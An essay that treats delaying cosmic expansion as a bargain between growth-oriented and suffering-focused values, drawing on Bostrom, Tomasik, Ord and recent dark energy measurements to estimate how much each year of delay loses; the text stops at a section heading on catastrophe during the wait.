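# Delaying cosmic expansion as a concession between growth-oriented and suffering-focused values

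## What the two sides want and what delay would concede

A civilisation from Earth might one day spread to other stars and, over billions of years, to other galaxies. If it did, nearly everyone who ever lives might live elsewhere. *Space governance*, an introduction to the subject by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that this future could go very well, with plentiful resources supporting many more lives worth living, or so badly, through conflict and greed, that life beyond Earth would be bad overall.

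Some people want to fill the reachable galaxies with worthwhile lives. Others think that doing so would create suffering on an unprecedented scale. One possible compromise is to postpone the expansion until people have found out how to do it without creating that suffering.

### Two views of a settled universe

Growth values are views on which a larger settled universe, with more worthwhile lives or other valuable things in it, is much better than a smaller one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave a well-known statement of them. He argues that stars are already burning with nobody using their light, when an advanced civilisation could have turned that energy into good lives, and he calls this loss astronomical waste. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars, and supposes that ten billion people could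 live around each. If those people live for about a century, each second of delay in settlement loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds run on computers instead of being biological humans, his estimate rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

The exact figures matter little to the argument. It rests on two conditions: one more good life counts for no less when many others exist, and it counts the same whenever someone lives it. A person can accept both without being a utilitarian. Bostrom points out that the conclusion also holds for someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, and that it still holds if only a significant part of what is good adds up in this way. He does assume that the lives would be worth living, but he calls this a weak assumption because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally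 decent conditions.

Holders of suffering-focused values are much less sure of that. They give preventing suffering strong or absolute priority over creating happiness or other goods. Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing future suffering, describes several ways that space settlement could cause suffering. Settlers might seed planets with wildlife, much of which would die painfully soon after birth. They might simulate evolution or wars in enough detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines", learning programs that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer, and which a civilisation might run in vast numbers because they are useful. He also expects risks that nobody has yet imagined.

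The list rests on an argument about energy. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run many orders of magnitude more minds, so total suffering would probably rise unless suffering were exceedingly rare among them. Tomasik estimates about a 70 percent chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents.

That forecast doesn't count happiness, and Tomasik grants that settlement would plausibly increase happiness too. So he and Bostrom could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether to launch. More evidence would help answer factual questions, like whether such programs are conscious and whether settlers would protect them, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement about values. Someone with growth values has no particular wish for simulated wars or programs in pain, and may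 well want to avoid them, which leaves room for a bargain.

### Why other galaxies are within reach, and for how long

None of this requires travelling faster than light. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that slower travel is enough if the travellers are machines that can copy themselves. A self-copying probe lands on an asteroid or planet, collects sunlight and raw material, builds the equipment it needs, and makes more probes, which leave for other stars or galaxies. The sender has to build only the first generation. Similarly, an acorn weighing a gram can use soil and sunlight to build a large structure that produces more acorns.

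Armstrong and Sandberg assume a self-copying payload of 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms, though they also consider an older, very cautious design that weighed 500 tons. The probe must carry the fuel to slow down at its destination, which adds to its mass. To stop the 30-gram payload from half the speed of light, a probe using nuclear fission would weigh about 35 tons. A 15-ton fusion probe could stop it from 80 percent of light speed, and an antimatter probe weighing only 5 kilograms could in principle stop it from 99 percent. If fixed installations launch the probes, so that they need no fuel for departure, the energy needed to start settling the whole reachable universe is about six hours of the Sun's output.

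Nobody has built anything of the kind. The estimate is based on what known physics allows and what later engineers might plausibly manage, and it assumes that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and automate any task. Armstrong and Sandberg say the efficiency of the fission rocket may be their least cautious number. Still, the bargain depends only on the broad conclusion that a civilisation already spread among the stars would have the resources to go further.

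Researchers still use the idea to ask why no alien probes have turned up here. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping in which the spread depends on how readily an untouched galaxy acquires probes, how fast the probes travel, and when in cosmic history they first appear. Postponing expansion changes when the probes first appear but not how fast they travel.

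The date matters because space is expanding. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together, but the distance to everything outside it grows, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. In standard cosmology, the expansion is also accelerating. A distant galaxy therefore recedes faster and faster while a probe travels toward it, and beyond a certain distance, even light leaving today would never reach it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years. The sphere inside it, which he calls the affectable universe, holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those now observable.

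This is the reachable universe at its largest. Probes averaging half the speed of light would get half as far in every direction and so reach an eighth of the volume. Whatever the speed, the reachable volume shrinks over time, currently by about one part in five billion each year. For someone with growth values, then, waiting is a loss, but on this measure a very small one.

### Trading across a moral disagreement

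People who disagree about what is good can sometimes both gain from the disagreement. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of what animals go through in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up some convenience in return for several hundred dollars a year towards the cause he cares about, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

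Paul's meat is a concession, something one side gives up in a bargain because the other side values it more. Both friends judge the deal against the no-deal outcome, which is what each expects if they don't agree. For them, that outcome is life as before. When two groups are competing for control of the future, someone has to estimate the no-deal outcome.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives a numerical example. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, including the suffering in it. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of taking complete control, and scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so without a deal each has an expected score of 50. The welfarists could offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists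 would miss least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this deal at 60. Both should then accept it, because a certain 60 is better than an expected 50.

The deal depends on each side's odds of winning. Ecologists with a 90 percent chance of winning would expect 90 and turn down 60. Tomasik accepts that bargains therefore reflect the balance of power, whatever anyone thinks is fair, which is awkward for his own side. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he predicts that the people who go on developing the technology will end up with most of the world's power and will tend to want to settle space. He thinks outright resistance has only a very small chance of working. Without a deal, then, space will probably be settled on someone else's terms, so the suffering-focused side has strong reason to take a modest offer. The growth side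 has less reason to make one. In return, it would get an end to opposition, some useful allies in thinking about what could go wrong, and perhaps insurance in case the suffering-focused side grows stronger. I would not expect these benefits to persuade it to give up much of what it wants, though it might give up a little.

Delay may be a concession that gives up little value. The research group Forethought argues in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that trade is much less likely to benefit both sides when both have linear preferences, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much to them. Many growth values have this form, so people who hold them will be reluctant to give up half the galaxies. But if they lose one five-billionth of the reachable volume, they lose only about one five-billionth of the value.

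Forethought also warns about threats, where a group commits itself to making something that others hate unless they meet its demands. A no-deal outcome is a fair baseline only if it reflects what each side would do anyway, without trying to extract concessions.

Trust is harder, and Ord separates it into two problems. Factual trust concerns whether the other party is keeping its promise, which receipts, inspections or deposits can help establish. Counterfactual trust concerns whether the other party would have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, and no contract can rule that out. The same doubt applies to delay. Bostrom ranks avoiding a civilisation-ending catastrophe far above settling quickly, so a planner with his values might choose to wait for safety's sake alone. If the growth side would have waited a thousand years regardless, it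 concedes only the time it waits beyond that and any conditions it accepts on what happens when the delay ends.

### The offer

Under the proposed compromise, people with growth-oriented values accept a later start to expansion, and people with suffering-focused values accept expansion once a welfare guarantee is met. The guarantee is an agreed standard for how sure people must be that settlement will not create severe suffering.

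In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik himself proposes letting others spread into space in exchange for stronger safeguards, without asking for a particular delay. The trade could still require waiting, because nobody can yet provide those safeguards. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes something similar: every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI guardian able to stop settlers from, among other things, creating astronomical suffering. Forethought accepts that this might mean holding back launches until people have settled the guardian's design and rules.

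The condition for launching matters as much as the date. Tomasik doubts that later generations would use their extra knowledge well, since he thinks most people with a huge new supply of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of them in agony. He still thinks waiting and learning more could plausibly benefit the winners enough for them to compensate the losers, but suffering reducers might need further concessions for nobody to end up worse off. A fixed wait of a million years, followed by a launch whatever anyone had learned, would give the growth side nearly everything it wanted and leave the suffering-focused side with the same future a million years later. A guarantee too strict for anyone to meet would fail the growth side instead, because the delay would never end.

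Whether the offer works depends on what is lost by delaying, what is gained, and whether the terms hold after launch. Delay puts more galaxies out of reach and brings a waiting risk, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that prevents expansion for good. The suffering-focused side gains a great deal if people use the time to learn which systems can suffer and how to protect them, but it may gain nothing if they only get richer and more impatient.

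Enforcement is difficult because no one can find out whether the guarantee holds until after the probes have left. The growth side waits first, then the suffering-focused side drops its objection and the probes launch. 80,000 Hours notes that a single burst of launches might eventually settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and that reversing the decision could be difficult. News of a broken promise in a distant galaxy would take millions of years to get back.

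## How much of the reachable universe each year of delay loses

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord used the standard model of cosmology to calculate that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Half of the calculation depends on how space will expand over the next hundred billion years, while the rest holds in almost any case.

### Why light leaving today has a limit

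Cosmologists use two measures of distance. Proper distance is what a very long tape measure would show at a single moment, and between galaxy groups it grows as space expands. Comoving distance removes the effect of expansion by dividing proper distance by the scale factor a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size now. The scale factor is 1 today, was close to 0 just after the Big Bang, and will be 2 when the gaps between galaxy groups have doubled. Galaxies hardly move in comoving terms, so their positions can serve as a fixed map for tracking a probe's progress.

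Light passes through one light-year of space each year. On the map, though, it advances only 1/a(t) light-years, so when the scale factor reaches 2 it will cover half a light-year of map per year. The farthest point that light leaving today can reach is the sum of all these yearly steps:

r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future.

Whether this sum is finite depends on how fast a(t) grows. The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, attributes the acceleration of the expansion to dark energy whose density never changes. On that assumption, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, light leaving today would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of map in the first 12 billion years, half that distance in the next 12 billion, a quarter in the next, and so on. The total would approach 17.3 billion light-years but never exceed it. Space is currently expanding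 slightly faster, at a rate that would double lengths in about 10 billion years, so the true total is a little lower, at 16.5 billion light-years.

This limit lies beyond the distance at which galaxies start to recede faster than light, about 14.4 billion light-years. Ord notes that even professional astronomers sometimes confuse the two distances. Light can still reach some galaxies in between, because the expansion carries the light outward as well.

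Light that left here at the Big Bang could eventually have reached regions that are now 62.9 billion light-years away. Anyone leaving now can reach only about 2 percent of that volume. Nearly all of the loss happened before anyone existed to launch a probe.

### One light-year, three galaxies

Because the scale factor is 1 today, light that leaves a year late misses one light-year of map. The radius of the reachable universe shrinks from 16.5 billion light-years to one light-year less. A sphere's volume goes with the cube of its radius, so a tiny fractional change in radius produces three times that change in volume:

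ΔV/V ≈ 3 × Δr/r = 3 / 16.5 billion = 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. He uses a density estimate that puts about 17.5 billion galaxies inside the sphere, and rounds the count up to 20 billion because it is so uncertain. Dividing 17.5 billion by 5.5 billion gives an average loss of roughly three galaxies a year, though all the galaxies in a group or cluster drop out of reach together.

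Each year of delay loses three galaxies, or thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that what matters is the loss relative to the whole reachable universe. The possible gains from waiting also apply to the whole. A year's delay makes up for its loss if it raises the chance of ever launching by one part in 5 billion, or improves what settlers achieve in every galaxy by that much. This argument works for anyone with growth-oriented values who sums value across galaxies, but it would not persuade someone who regards each galaxy as irreplaceable, as a conservationist might regard a species.

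Delay first loses the most distant reachable galaxies, which probes would have reached last. Light leaving today would come within one light-year of the edge of the reachable region, measured in today's distances, only after space had stretched about 17-billion-fold. That is 34 doublings, which take roughly 400 billion years. A probe at light speed would reach half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion. Anyone who cares even slightly about early arrival should therefore mind losing a galaxy at the edge less than losing an average one. The starlight that burns unused everywhere during the delay is a separate loss.

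### Longer delays

Ord gives rounded losses for delays of different lengths. The right-hand column shows what the losses would be if they grew linearly, by one part in 5.5 billion per year.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% | 0.18% |
| 100 million years | about 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | 18% |
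| 10 billion years | about 80% | 182% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% | 2,727% |

The straight-line rule is accurate to within a few percent of the loss for delays of up to a few hundred million years. At a billion years it is slightly too high, since Ord's formula gives 17 percent before rounding. At 5.5 billion years the rule predicts that nothing is left, but about 37 percent would still be reachable. The loss slows because a smaller sphere has less surface, so each light-year off the radius removes fewer galaxies, and because each year of delay takes less than a light-year off the radius as the scale factor grows.

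Treating the loss as compounding gives a much better rule. Each year removes about one part in 5.5 billion of what is still reachable. That fraction barely changes, because the maximum reachable proper distance grows only slightly, from 16.5 billion light-years today towards 17.3 billion. The reachable universe therefore halves about every 4 billion years. A delay of a million years loses one part in 5,500, and losing the first 1 percent takes about 55 million years.

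The last row of the table concerns the Local Group, the gravitationally bound group that includes our galaxy. Its 54 other galaxies stay reachable however long anyone waits. In about 150 billion years they will be the only other galaxies still reachable, because light leaving the Local Group will no longer be able to reach even the neighbouring group. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Ord cites earlier estimates of this date that range from 100 to 175 billion years. He calls the time before it the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

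Once galaxy groups become isolated, life can no longer spread from one to another, but it could continue in the groups already settled. Stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years. Ord thinks most of the lives that could ever be lived would come during the very long era of isolation. Under the standard model, the growth side would therefore lose some galaxies by delaying, but hardly any of the time to use the rest.

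### Slower probes lose the same share

Real probes would travel slower than light, but this makes little difference to the proportional loss. At half the speed of light, a probe's total reach is 8.25 billion light-years, and a year's delay shortens it by half a light-year. The fractional loss of volume is 3 × 0.5 / 8.25 billion, which is again one part in 5.5 billion. The probe's speed multiplies both the reach and the yearly loss, so it cancels out of the fraction.

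The number of galaxies lost depends on travel speed. At a tenth of light speed, only a thousandth of the galaxies are within reach, and delay loses about one every three centuries.

Ord applies the rule down to about 2 percent of light speed. A probe that slow can travel about 330 million light-years, which is near the scale at which matter starts to look evenly spread. With a shorter reach, the loss would depend on where the nearest clusters and voids lie. Below about 0.2 percent of light speed, a probe might never escape the Milky Way. Slower probes also become isolated sooner, after about 80 billion years at 2 percent of light speed.

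All this assumes the probe keeps up its average speed. Expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so it would need to keep its engine running or break the journey into shorter hops. A probe that only coasted could lose up to half its reach.

### If dark energy is not constant

The figures so far assume that dark energy is constant, which Ord warns is not settled. This assumption affects the total reach, which sums over the whole future of the expansion, but not the loss of one light-year next year, because the scale factor is 1 today by definition. The fractional loss is 3 divided by the reach in light-years, so a year's delay loses a smaller fraction if light can eventually get farther.

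Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. As space expands, dark energy keeps a constant density if w = −1, thins out if w is higher, and grows denser if w is lower.

Small departures from w = −1 are very unlikely to change whether a bargain is acceptable. Repeating Ord's calculation with w fixed at −0.9 gives a reach of about 19.5 billion light-years and a yearly loss of one part in 6.5 billion. With w fixed at −1.1, the reach is 14.3 billion light-years and the yearly loss is one part in 4.8 billion.

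If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the expansion would stop accelerating and the sum of yearly steps would grow without limit. A probe could eventually reach any galaxy, so delay would put none permanently out of reach. Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources. Most matter may decay before probes reach the more distant places, and a civilisation would eventually meet others expanding towards it. A late start might then still leave it with less, because rivals would already have settled more of the space in between.

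If w instead stays below −1, dark energy grows denser as the universe expands, which speeds up the expansion until the scale factor becomes infinite at a finite time, called the Big Rip. Before then, expansion tears apart galaxy clusters, then galaxies, solar systems, planets and finally atoms. Under constant dark energy, settlers who leave late still have trillions of years ahead of them, but with a Big Rip coming, each year of delay leaves them one year less in every galaxy, including this one.

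This deadline matters less the further away it is. With w fixed at −1.1, the Big Rip is about 115 billion years away, so a year's wait uses up one part in 115 billion of the remaining time. That is a far smaller fraction than the one part in 4.8 billion of the reachable volume that the same wait would lose. A Big Rip would increase the loss from delay, but even a million-year wait would still lose little unless w were much further below −1.

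A Big Crunch, in which expansion reverses and the universe collapses, would also set a deadline, although distant galaxies would eventually start moving closer instead of farther away. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls it a remote possibility, with hints of it in some of the new data.

### The evidence for change

The new data come mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies, which astronomers use to measure cosmic distances. They combine these measurements with observations of the cosmic microwave background, which is light left over from the early universe, and of type Ia supernovae, which are exploding stars with nearly the same intrinsic brightness, so the dimmer they look, the farther away they are.

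If dark energy is constant, these measurements don't quite fit together. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy*, a 2026 review, puts the mismatch between DESI and the microwave background at 2 to 3.7 standard deviations (σ). Chance alone would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually require 5σ before they announce a discovery.

The mismatch is smaller if dark energy changes over time. Cosmologists usually model this change as w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is today's value of w and wₐ measures how much w has changed. Constant dark energy means w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. In 2025, DESI's second data release combined with microwave background data differed from those values at 3.1σ, and adding supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey raised this to 4.2σ, according to *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026).

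The 4.2σ result has since fallen to 3.2σ. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Supernovae Unite* that a re-analysis of the same supernovae improved their calibration and corrected two errors, one in the treatment of dust and one in which a weight of one third had been rounded to 0.3. New estimates of the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies moved a second collection up from 2.8σ to 3.2σ and a third down from 3.8σ to 3.4σ. DESI's own latest figures, in *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), range from 3.0σ to 3.5σ depending on the collection. The strongest result is now weaker, but the case depends less on which collection of supernovae is used.

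Camilleri and colleagues then merged two of the collections into a set of 2,884 likely supernovae. Combined with the other measurements, this set favours changing dark energy at 3.3σ, or 3.1σ by a slightly different method, with w₀ about −0.86 and wₐ about −0.60. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, favours changing dark energy only weakly.

The Dark Energy Survey has also tested this with much more of its own data. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.2σ preference for dynamical dark energy from that survey alone, and 3.0σ after adding DESI and the microwave background. When the team left out each kind of measurement in turn, the result stayed between 2.3σ and 3.2σ. It was 2.6σ without any supernovae, so supernova calibration cannot be the whole explanation. The best fit always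 had w₀ above −1 and wₐ below 0, meaning that dark energy is weakening now.

There are two reasons to doubt that dark energy is changing. A change should affect how matter clumps together as well as how far away things are, but Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, conclude that the signal still comes mainly from distances. The microwave background might also be misleading, because some of its light scattered off free electrons on the way here. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) shows that if more of it scattered than cosmologists normally assume, the evidence from DESI and the microwave background disappears, and adding supernovae leaves evidence of less than 2σ. This explanation requires setting aside the large-scale polarisation data that normally fix the amount of scattering.

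In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested that the expansion of the universe isn't accelerating, which would remove the limit on how far we could reach. *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) rejects that conclusion, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) also reports that the expansion is accelerating.

The amount lost to delay depends more on the direction of the signal than on its exact strength. In the best fits, w was below −1 in the distant past and has since risen above it, so they give no particular support to a Big Rip. If the formula continues to hold, with the values from Camilleri and colleagues, acceleration ends in roughly 10 billion years. After that there is no limit on how far a probe can eventually go, so delay would lose no galaxies. But the formula is a convenient straight line fitted to the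 past, and no survey can observe what dark energy will do next. Growth-minded planners can reasonably keep using Ord's figure, since the change that the data favour, if it continues, would only reduce the loss from waiting.

Better evidence is coming. The first main set of images and catalogues from the European space telescope Euclid came out in November 2026, but the products needed for cosmology are scheduled for June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*). *Constraining Dynamical Dark Energy with Tomographic Galaxy and CMB Weak Lensing* (2026) estimates that data of the quality expected from the Rubin and Simons observatories could raise a 3.0σ result to about 5.2σ if today's best-fit values hold up, but describes this as optimistic. Waiting ten years for an answer would put about thirty of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach.

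## Bostrom's trade of ten million years for one percentage point of risk

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates the loss from delay using much rougher figures than Ord's. He first counts the lives that would be lost, which seems to favor speed, and then argues that safety matters far more.

### Counting the lost lives

Bostrom's lower estimate assumes ten billion biological people around each of ten trillion stars, which gives the Virgo Supercluster a population of 10^23. If each life lasts a century, that is 10^23 lives per century, or about 30 trillion per second.

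For the higher estimate, he replaces biological people with computer simulations. He assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. Simulating convincing surroundings for each mind would add little computation. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. That is again the number of lives per century, or about 3 × 10^28 a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

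The higher figure is a quadrillion times the lower one, and the whole difference depends on whether a simulated person counts as a person. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on Bostrom's idea, states the assumption that whatever matters morally about a brain, such as consciousness, depends on how the brain functions and not on what it is made of. Bostrom gives the biological figure for readers who doubt this. He also mentions an estimate of 10^46 lives a century, but he doesn't rely on it because it assumes that people could use all the energy now running down, and no known technology comes close to that.

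Bostrom limits his calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of the reachable universe, because the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilization will have settled part of it first.

It may seem odd to say that a second's delay loses a second of a fully settled supercluster, when settling it would take tens of millions of years. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a way to see why. Draw a graph of how much value humanity produces at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. A later start moves the whole build-up to the right, but the stars still run down on their own schedule. The lost area is roughly

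loss ≈ (value per year at the peak − value per year now) × years of delay.

In effect, the delay replaces some time at the peak with the same amount of time at today's level, which is so small by comparison that Bostrom can ignore it.

Delaying expansion loses value only if something outside the civilisation's control sets the end date. Galaxies recede and stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone has started expanding, so the growth side does lose something by waiting. It would lose nothing if settlers always destroyed themselves a fixed time after they started expanding, with some weapon they eventually invent, because waiting a year would then postpone the end by a year as well.

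### Why safety outweighs speed

On these numbers, settling the supercluster one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. But the calculation assumes that settlement happens, and someone who wants as many good lives as possible has to multiply the number of lives by the chance that they will ever exist. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People today could speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

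If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years is 1 percent of that time. On this assumption, his two estimates give the following results.

| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Lives per century | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives in a billion years | 10^30 | 10^45 |
| Expected lives gained from one percentage point less risk | 10^28 | 10^43 |
| Delay that would lose as many lives | 10 million years | 10 million years |

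The columns differ by a factor of a quadrillion in every row except the last, where they match. The number of lives per century multiplies both the loss from waiting and the benefit of safety, so it cancels out. Losing 30 trillion lives a second is the same as losing a billionth of the total each year. The loss is a huge number of lives but a tiny share of the total because the total is so large.

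A percentage point isn't quite the same as 1 percent of the value. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, a gain of 1.25 percent. If each year of delay removes one part in T of whatever is left, the longest wait worth accepting is

d = T × ln(p₂ / p₁),

where p₁ is the chance of success without the wait and p₂ the chance with it, after counting any danger that the wait adds. With T at a billion years, going from 80 to 81 percent is worth about 12 million years of delay. Going from 10 to 11 percent is worth about 95 million. The worse the odds are now, the longer it makes sense to wait for the same one-point improvement.

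### What the growth side should charge

The value of a single galaxy cancels out of a bargain in the same way if value is linear in resources. By Ord's figures, the growth side would then lose about 0.018 percent of the total value by waiting a million years, whether each galaxy would have a thousand inhabitants or 10^36. It would lose a smaller share if each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before.

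The absolute numbers do matter when the other side offers something on a human scale. Leaving side effects aside, a planner who accepts Bostrom's lower estimate should refuse to delay settlement by one second to save a billion lives today, because that delay would lose 30 trillion potential lives. The same planner should accept a million-year delay if it raises the chance of eventual settlement by 0.02 percentage points. So in exchange for a delay, the suffering-focused side has to offer something that affects how likely settlement is or how well it goes, rather than donations to ordinary charities or support on unrelated political issues.

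### Ten million years or 55 million

At Ord's rate, losing 1 percent of the reachable universe takes about 55 million years, more than five times Bostrom's figure. The two figures don't conflict, because Bostrom says "over" 10 million. His 10 million is 1 percent of a billion years, a cautious round minimum for how long galaxies last. Ord's 55 million is 1 percent of 5.5 billion years, which comes from the rate at which galaxies become unreachable.

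The two figures also measure different losses. Bostrom counts the lives that nearby stars could have supported, while Ord counts galaxies at the far edge of the reachable region. A delay of ten million years puts none of the Virgo Supercluster out of reach, since all of it is close by on this scale. The growth side suffers both losses, so the total loss from a year's delay is Ord's figure plus something for the wasted starlight.

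### How much the unused starlight adds

If settlers can live only on starlight, they can never use the light that escapes before they arrive. The Sun has about five billion years of steady burning left, so a star like it loses roughly one part in five billion of its remaining light each year. Adding that to Ord's loss gives a total of one part in 2.6 billion a year, so the first 1 percent is lost in about 26 million years.

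Even this figure is probably too high. The farther half of the reachable galaxies are more than 30 billion years away at light speed, and the Sun-like stars shining there now will have burnt out long before any probe arrives, however soon it leaves. Many of the stars still shining will be red dwarfs. The smallest of these burn for trillions of years, so a year's delay wastes a much smaller share of their light.

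The loss nearly vanishes if settlers can use the matter in stars as well as the light. Ord calculates that less than 0.1 percent of the mass of stars will ever become starlight. Almost all the rest remains in gas and burnt-out remnants after the stars stop shining. Settlers could extract energy from this matter by feeding it into a black hole. As it spirals inward, it heats up and radiates away 5.7 percent of its mass, at least 57 times what the stars would have given off. Stuart Armstrong's *To reduce astronomical waste* (2013) suggests dropping stars slowly into small black holes and using the Hawking radiation, the faint glow that physicists expect black holes to emit as they evaporate. In principle, that could release nearly all of the mass as energy.

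The Sun turns about one part in 14 trillion of its mass into light each year. For settlers who can extract 5.7 percent of a star's mass as energy, a year of unused sunlight is about one part in 800 billion of the energy available to them, which is negligible next to Ord's one part in 5.5 billion. Nobody knows how to build a power station that could extract that much, and Ord notes that the engineering obstacles are considerable. But the trade doesn't depend on one, because even settlers who could only collect starlight would have to wait much longer than Bostrom's 10 million years to lose 1 percent.

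### Christiano's bound

In *Astronomical waste*, a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, Paul Christiano (2013) gets a similar rate with almost no astronomy. The universe is at least 10 billion years old, so he argues that it can't be losing more than about one part in 10 billion of its accessible value each year. If it had been losing value much faster, very little should be left. At his rate, losing 1 percent would take 100 million years.

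This fails as a strict upper limit because Ord's current figure of one part in 5.5 billion is almost twice as high. The past average was even higher. The region that light from here can reach has shrunk to about 2 percent of its original volume in 13.8 billion years, an average loss of one part in 3.4 billion of the remaining volume each year.

The reasoning does hold for losses measured against the original total. The loss can't exceed the original amount, so over 13.8 billion years it can't average more than one part in 13.8 billion of that amount per year. But anyone deciding today whether to wait cares about the loss as a share of what remains, and the same loss is a much bigger share once most of the original has gone.

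The age of the universe is also only moderate evidence about the future. A steady past doesn't rule out a Big Rip or another process that speeds up later. And a civilisation can only ask the question while there is still something left to reach, so the fact that something is left is weaker evidence than it might seem.

The EA Forum entry makes the argument more carefully. It treats one part in 10 billion as the yearly loss someone should expect before looking at the evidence, and the observed rates at which space expands and stars burn down are roughly in line with that figure. This version holds up well, because its estimate is within a factor of two or three of Ord's and assumes nothing about dark energy. In the entry's comparison of losses over a decade, delay might reduce all attainable value by a billionth, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe reduces it by a thousandth,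 a million times as much. An error of two or three times in the yearly loss would not change which loss is far larger.

### Improvements that only one side values

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk. But as Ord shows, making every moment of the future 1 percent better is worth as much as making survival 1 percent more likely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges Bostrom's rule on similar grounds. The main defence of the rule is that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or one very large amount, so only the odds of getting the large amount are worth changing. If the future's value could fall anywhere in between, people have reason to wait for a better future as well as a safer one.

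Faster probes are the simplest example. Armstrong would wait a million years for probes that were 0.1 percent faster. They would reach 0.1 percent farther in every direction, which adds 0.3 percent to the reachable volume, while the wait would lose only 0.018 percent. Armstrong estimates that slightly more than one galaxy is lost each year and Ord estimates three, but the advice to wait would be the same with either estimate.

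Ord adds that an improvement counts in full only if it would never have happened otherwise, which rules out many of these waits. Suppose settlers would work out a better way of living a thousand years after they arrived. Working it out before launch then gains a thousand years of better living in each galaxy, which can't justify a wait of millions of years. A long wait makes sense for things that are hard to fix later, such as the goals built into the first probes.

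The welfare guarantee might be one of those things, but its value to the growth side depends on how its members count suffering. Some want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. If they expect suffering to cancel 1 percent of the value of a settled universe, and the guarantee would permanently prevent all that suffering, then by their own values it is worth waiting up to 55 million years for the guarantee, even if they got nothing else in return.

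Others on the growth side might care only about how many flourishing lives there are, or about what civilisation achieves. They would see no value in the guarantee, however much suffering it prevents, so Bostrom's arithmetic gives them no reason to accept the 0.018 percent loss from a million-year wait. They would need some other benefit, though a very small one would be enough. If the suffering-focused side dropped its opposition in return, and this raised the chance of eventual expansion from 90 percent to 90.02 percent, that would make up for the loss.

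## When waiting is expensive for growth values

By waiting a million years, the growth side loses only 0.018 percent of the reachable universe if civilisation survives the wait, nobody else takes the galaxies first, and the launch eventually happens. This estimate also depends on valuing a life in the distant future as much as one today. If any of these assumptions fails, a year of delay can lose many times more value than the receding galaxies account for, in some cases millions of times more.

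### A catastrophe during the wait

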